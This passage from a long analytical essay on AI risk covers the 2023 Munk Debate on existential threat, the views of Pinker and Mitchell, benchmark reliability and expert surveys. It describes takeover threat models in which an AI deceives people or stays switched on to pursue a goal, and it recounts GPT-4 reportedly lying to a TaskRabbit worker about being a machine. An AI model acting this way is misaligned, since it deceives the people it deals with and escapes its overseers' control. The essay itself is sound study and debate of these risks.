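Newer models do much better, at least on sums this easy. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o and two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had never released its trick questions, so the experimenters had Opus write new ones. At first, accuracy fell about as much as before. Then they had another model, GPT-5.5, remove every question whose extra clause might reasonably affect the answer. On the 117 of 945 questions that remained, accuracy fell by between zero and two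 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The experimenters concluded that the models had mostly been sensibly guessing that a detail was there for a reason.

This is partly convincing, because some of the discarded clauses were ambiguous, such as one that reclassified a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. But a filter that relies on a language model's judgement may also remove the questions that confuse language models, and the two models that audited the questions often disagreed. The kiwi problem isn't very ambiguous.

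Irrelevant details still mislead models on harder material, even though the kiwi problem has become easy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length before answering scored higher overall but lost about as much accuracy as the others. Their explanations stayed fluent and followed logically to the wrong answer, so a reader who checked only whether the argument was logical would have missed the mistake. Irrelevant details mislead economics students too, so the drop doesn't by itself show that machines think in an alien way.

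An average score can also hide inconsistent answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's overall score by half a point or less, but some individual answers flipped between right and wrong.

Mitchell argues more broadly that scores on benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to advertise their models, can be misleading. Sometimes the questions have leaked into the training data. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones. Sometimes a system is right for the wrong reason, as when a network learned to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. And people who design exams for humans assume that the candidate hasn't memorised much of the internet. She adds that a job is more than a list of tasks, so a model that passes tests in radiology or programming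 may be a long way from replacing a radiologist or a programmer.

These are good reasons to distrust a test score, but they matter less when a machine does something nobody had done before, because there was no answer for it to memorise.

### What had happened by December 2026

By December 2026 general-purpose models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI had also advanced in mathematics. Mitchell herself, in The Yale Review, credits large AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and with helping people solve long-standing problems.

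Pinker's expectations about gadgets have held up poorly, and general-purpose AI has so far turned out more like Aaronson's computer than like the nuclear vacuum cleaner. In 2018 he called each AI system an "idiot savant", with little ability to leap to problems it wasn't set up to solve. In 2022 he noted that no one was using GPT-3 to answer their email, and asked why anyone would want one machine for everything instead of the best possible machine for each job. Companies built the general machine anyway, because the same training made it useful for email, legal briefs and programming, and customers paid for it.

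The results in mathematics also weaken Pinker's argument about exponential search. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, as does the number of possible theories, yet AI systems find proofs good enough for Olympiad gold. Pinker was right that success in such a search depends on the quality of the thinking and not just its speed, but machines can evidently have some of that quality too. The results don't affect his point about waiting for experiments, since mathematics needs hardly any.

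Mitchell has made mistakes of her own besides her timetable. In 2021 she expected the cycle of AI booms and "winters" to continue, but no winter has come. She also cited the description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence" as an example of the monkey-and-moon fallacy. That criticism still looks right for the chess computer Deep Blue, which did not lead to anything very general, but wrong for GPT-3, whose successors do a large share of programmers' work. Some philosophers and scientists now go much further. In a Nature commentary covered by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist.

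Mitchell can reply that these systems still lack common sense and a self, and so aren't generally intelligent in her sense. But that reply removes most of the reassurance her argument offered. In her Science essay she recalls that scholars once expected chess, translation and conversation to require general human-level intelligence, and were wrong each time. She takes this as a warning about trusting our intuitions. It also shows that machines can gain such abilities without the rest of the human mind, as they now have with programming and mathematical proof. If a machine can do all that without human values, it is hard to be confident that it would need them to deceive people or break into computers.

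Pinker and Mitchell's shared claim, that intelligence is not a single quantity, has held up better. In 2026, machine abilities improve unevenly, and a model's success at one task doesn't reliably predict its success at the next. But this doesn't necessarily refute the takeover argument, because a machine would only have to beat people at the abilities that decided the contest. Humans, for example, came to dominate animals that could run faster, climb better and smell more keenly than they could.

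Foom, the rapid and runaway self-improvement of AI, has not happened either. Models write most of the code at the companies that build them, but making a better model also requires new ideas about training, and someone has to test each idea on real chips.

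## How much weight should an unproven catastrophe get? The 2023 Munk Debate

Nobody can test by experiment whether a superintelligent machine would take over, so people have to decide how seriously to take an unproven danger. On 22 June 2023, the audience at a sold-out concert hall in Toronto voted on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates.

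Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for the motion. Mitchell spoke against it with Yann LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist. Bengio and LeCun had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, and Tegmark had recently helped lead a public call for a moratorium on AI research. Mitchell had already argued over much the same question with Stuart Russell on an episode of the series' podcast, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

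### Mitchell's case

Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording, reports that Mitchell considered three ways AI might wipe out humanity and rejected all of them.

One feared catastrophe was a machine that turns against people. In an interview published by The Hub before the debate, Mitchell said that today's systems "have no agency of their own" and don't want anything. She thought press reports left out how much people were doing. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being a machine. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even reach the web. A person had suggested using the hiring site TaskRabbit and had typed everything in. Her correction is useful, but it doesn't settle who thought of the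 lie, which is what matters for judging whether machines might deceive us.

Another scenario was a machine that tries to help but misinterprets its instructions. Mitchell answered, as usual, that a machine without common sense wouldn't be smarter than people, and that nobody sensible would give such a machine unchecked power.

In the last scenario, a group of people who want to destroy humanity use AI to do it. In the interview she called this "the only plausible one", but she doubted that AI would give such people a new kind of power. She said in the debate that terrorists can already find out how to make weapons online, and that an attack on everybody would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. Drawing on her own field, she told The Hub that complex systems are fragile but also resilient.

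Layers of protection work best when they fail for unrelated reasons. If an accident has a one in ten chance of getting past each of four independent barriers, it has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past them all. But an intelligent attacker looks for whatever the barriers have in common, such as the same software. So Mitchell's argument is stronger for accidents and clumsy terrorists than for the kind of machine Bengio and Tegmark had in mind.

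She also pointed out that people have been predicting superintelligent machines since the 1950s and have been wrong every time. In The Yale Review she cites Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. She also cites Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Ten years later there is a shortage of them. Forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress. Tegmark told The Hub that three years before the debate, most AI researchers had thought a machine that mastered language was decades away.

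Mitchell denied only that AI was a threat in the foreseeable future, and she didn't say how many years that was. Asked about AI 500 years from now, she told The Hub, "There's no way I could possibly answer."

### LeCun's case

LeCun wanted the audience to vote the same way for different reasons. He thought people would eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that making them safe was an engineering problem, like making a turbojet safe, which nobody could have done in 1930 because turbojets hadn't been built yet. He expected engineers to start with a machine about as clever as a mouse, check that it behaved safely, and then build smarter ones. If they couldn't make a machine safe, they wouldn't build it, just as nobody built the nuclear-powered cars planned in the 1950s.

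LeCun's arguments were much closer to Pinker's than Mitchell's were. He denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. His example was orangutans, which are clever but have no interest in dominating others; Pinker uses shmoos to make the same point. LeCun also said that if bad people used AI, good people would have more and better AI.

LeCun was less reassuring about the systems that companies were already selling. He told The Hub that large language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and predicted that they would disappear within five years. The five years end in mid-2028, and in June 2026 Mitchell still described these models as the basis of today's chatbots. LeCun had designed a replacement that would pursue set objectives within built-in safety constraints. Nobody had built it, so "we don't know if it works", but he said he had a solution and wasn't worried. A listener could reasonably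 take this as an argument for the resolution.

Tegmark summed up the disagreement by imagining the debaters on a ship. Bengio has heard that there may be a waterfall ahead. Mitchell isn't convinced there is one. LeCun says that there is, but that they can work out what to do when they get closer.

### The replies

Mitchell said that AI systems want nothing. Bengio and Tegmark replied that a user can give a system a goal, and a program wrapped around it can keep it working towards that goal. Deception or staying switched on may then help the system reach the goal, which is the argument from instrumental goals again.

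Bengio replied to the complaint that there was no evidence by saying there was at least evidence of a trend. People can see AI systems getting more capable, whereas they have no reason to believe in a teapot orbiting between Jupiter and Saturn. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his own mind, but his concern didn't depend on superintelligence being close. "Even if it was 20 years into the future, I would be worried," he told The Hub, because governments had done little about climate change for decades.

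Tegmark added that people could lose control to AI even without a rogue machine or a terrorist. If AI makes better decisions, companies with AI chief executives will beat companies without them, as will armies and governments that rely on AI. People would hand over control one sensible step at a time and end up with no power and no economic use. Mitchell answered in her interview that she saw no evidence for this, because AI wouldn't be capable enough any time soon to replace people in every part of life. Her reply addressed only the timing, and she gave no reason why the process wouldn't happen if AI did become capable enough.

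### Who won?

Before the speeches, 67 per cent of the audience backed the resolution, 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end of the night, so the organisers emailed ballots to ticket-holders. Munk Debates' result page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing against the resolution and a win for Mitchell and LeCun.

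Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts the gain at four points. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) originally gave the final vote as 61 to 39, but a reader's comment below it reports the organisers' tally as 64 to 36 and a "4% gain". Rounding could explain the discrepancy between the tally and the gain. If support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent, for example, the totals would round to 67 and 64, three points apart, but the drop of 3.8 points would round to four.

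Mitchell and LeCun won because they gained votes during the debate, which is how the Munk Debates choose a winner. Nearly two-thirds of the voters still thought that AI posed an existential threat.

This way of scoring also favours whichever side starts behind, because it has more people to win over. Suppose one in ten people on each side switched, regardless of the speeches. The resolution would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, ending at 63.6 per cent, almost exactly the recorded result. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net change of three points doesn't show that, since people may have moved both ways. We also don't know how many people answered the email. The vote is poor evidence about who argued better, and even poorer evidence about AI.

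Listeners who wrote about the debate mostly favored the side they already agreed with. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments and that Mitchell was dismissive. A podcast commentary listed on Chartable sided with Mitchell and argued that Bengio had relied on speculation about future technology.

### What "poses a threat" means

Part of the trouble was the resolution, which didn't say how likely a threat has to be or when it has to arrive.

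Tegmark suggested that even a small chance of catastrophe made AI an existential threat. By that standard, asteroids are one too. LeCun had compared the risk from AI to the risk from asteroids, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Mitchell wanted scientific evidence of a threat. She didn't claim that the chance was zero, but she wouldn't put a number on it. With standards this different, two people could agree that the chance of extinction was 1 per cent and still vote on opposite sides.

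The debaters also switched between whether superintelligence was dangerous and whether it was near. A volcano that geologists expect to erupt in eighty years is still a threat to the town below it. To argue from timing that AI poses no threat, Mitchell would have to be very confident about what thousands of researchers won't discover over several decades. Her doubts about language models support only part of that confidence, because some of those researchers are working on other methods.

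The confusion with LeCun was over whether to count the danger before or after people deal with it. Cholera is hardly a threat in Toronto, because the city treats its water. But the engineers who treat the water need to think of cholera as a threat, or they might stop. LeCun and Bengio may not have disagreed much about the facts. LeCun argued that AI posed no existential threat because people would make it safe, and Bengio argued that they would make it safe only if they admitted there was a threat.

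### Multiplying ignorance

Pinker had made a more general objection to this kind of reasoning a few months earlier, in an email discussion with the political commentator Richard Hanania, prompted by Hanania's article on the diminishing returns to intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reprints a paragraph in which Pinker says that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and add one doubtful step after another, which "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals".

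Suppose a takeover requires five things to happen, and each has a 60 per cent chance. The chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so the takeover is improbable even though each step is more likely than not. People tend to miss this because details make a story feel more believable, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Pinker explained this mistake while talking about conspiracy theories in a 2024 interview, published by The Singju Post as *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things*.

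He is right about detailed stories. The chance that events will follow *AI 2027*, down to the factories on the icecaps and the biological weapons in mid-2030, must be tiny. But the general claim that AI might take over somehow covers many stories, so it can be fairly likely even if each one is unlikely.

An 8 per cent risk of catastrophe is high. Few people would board a plane with an 8 per cent chance of crashing, and this risk would apply to everyone. An 8 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 640 million expected deaths. Tegmark also named three possible routes to disaster: a machine with the wrong goal, a person with bad intentions, and gradual defeat by competition. If each had an independent 8 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 78 per cent, leaving a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe.

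The routes aren't independent, because all of them need people to build superhuman AI first. If the 60 per cent step is this shared one, the total falls slightly, to about 20 per cent.

A shared cause can matter much more within a chain. The 60 per cent for each step has to be the chance of that step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. If we learned that a machine had become far more capable than people and had a goal it would resist changing, we would probably raise our estimate that it could get its way. Suppose the first step has a 60 per cent chance and each of the other four has a 90 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened. The total is then 39 per cent, and someone who estimated each step separately at 60 per cent and multiplied would get only 8 per cent, which is too low.

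Optimistic scenarios also depend on several things going right. LeCun's requires engineers to find a safe design, companies to use it, and people with good intentions to stay ahead of those without. Even if each had a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be only 73 per cent.

Pinker's deeper point is that none of these numbers is a measurement. In a newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that since we can't replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, a probability for such an event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Historical data don't help much either, because the most extreme events are too few to show a reliable pattern. But this undermines low estimates as well as high ones. In the same essay, Pinker complains of exotic scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities", but an unknown probability may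 not be small, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the risk.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is therefore a good way to argue against someone who is certain of doom, but it can't show that the risk is negligible. To show that, Pinker needs one of the steps to be close to impossible, so he has to return to his arguments about motives and intelligence.

He still relied on them in the 2024 interview. He said the "doomers" hadn't made a good case, and that the idea of an AI improving itself without limit rested on confusing being smarter with being "infallible and omniscient". For AI safety, he proposed not giving the machines access to the grid. By September 2025 he was less sure of his instincts about the technology. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*, he said that language models could do more than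 he would have guessed, and that his intuitions might be useless at such a scale. This didn't make him more worried about takeover. In his most recent statement on the subject, the November 2026 essay answering Scott Alexander, he still treats it as a fantasy.

### Asking the experts

In 2023 many people repeated the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. Mitchell traced it to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which contacted more than 4,000 researchers. Of the 738 who replied, only 162 answered the question behind the claim. Their median answer was 10 per cent, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people. The question also covered permanent and severe loss of human power.

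Mitchell was right that 81 people were too few to support such a claim. But AI Impacts repeated the survey later in 2023 and got 2,778 responses. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. So the claim was roughly true of the people who responded, though most of the researchers contacted once again did not respond. Pinker's objection still applies, because knowing how to build a neural network doesn't make anyone good at forecasting catastrophes.

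Numbers like these also change as people pass them on. Von Wendt's post originally gave 10 to 50 per cent as Bengio's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for superhuman AI, not catastrophe, and that he had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### What alarm costs

Pinker thinks that responding to this uncertainty by worrying just in case does harm of its own. In the newspaper essay he argues that false alarms can be catastrophic. His examples are the "missile gap", which set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which George W. Bush justified by saying that America couldn't wait for proof that might come as a mushroom cloud.

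The invasion of Iraq is a good warning against drastic action on thin evidence. But weapons inspectors were in the country until just before the invasion, and one lesson might be that they should have been allowed to finish. Investigating the risk from AI likewise requires much less sacrifice than taking drastic action against it.

Pinker also worries about fatalism, because people who think humanity is doomed may see no reason to give anything up to save it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the bleak outlook meant people should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. The survey links pessimism with looking after one's own, but it doesn't show that warnings cause either, or that those people had stopped trying to prevent anything. Bengio, for example, took climate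 activists as his model because they keep going when they have every reason to be discouraged. When the 2024 interviewer asked about threats to American democracy, Pinker himself said that worrying about foreseeable risks makes them less likely to happen.

His claim that people have limited attention is harder to answer, and Mitchell made a version of it in Toronto. She argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation, bias and lost jobs, and that it could deprive people of the benefits of AI in medicine and science. She compared it to restricting vaccines because of unfounded fears. She also told The Hub that it was "great marketing" for a company to call its product powerful enough to destroy humanity.

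As an argument against the resolution, this assumes what it needs to prove, which is that the risk is negligible. Attention to extinction is a waste if the chance is one in 100 million, but hardly if it is 8 per cent. The argument has more force as advice about priorities, because a legislator who spends a year on one AI bill may not get round to another. Still, the two kinds of harm often call for the same work. A regulator who can make a company test its model and report what went wrong will learn about biased answers as well as dangerous behaviour.

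By 2026 Mitchell was concerned with how the way people think of AI shapes the law. In The Yale Review she writes that if we think of AI as a tool, we might regulate its uses as we do new medical devices or car designs. If we think of it as an agent that may "go rogue", we will want more aggressive regulation, such as limits on the computing power for training and "compelling evidence" that a system won't deceive people on its own initiative.

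The contrast holds for limits on computing power, since nobody rations steel to make cars safer. It is much weaker for the demand for evidence, because makers of risky medical devices already have to show that their products are safe before selling them. Tegmark cited the agency that approves new medicines as his model for regulating AI, both in his interview and on stage in Toronto.
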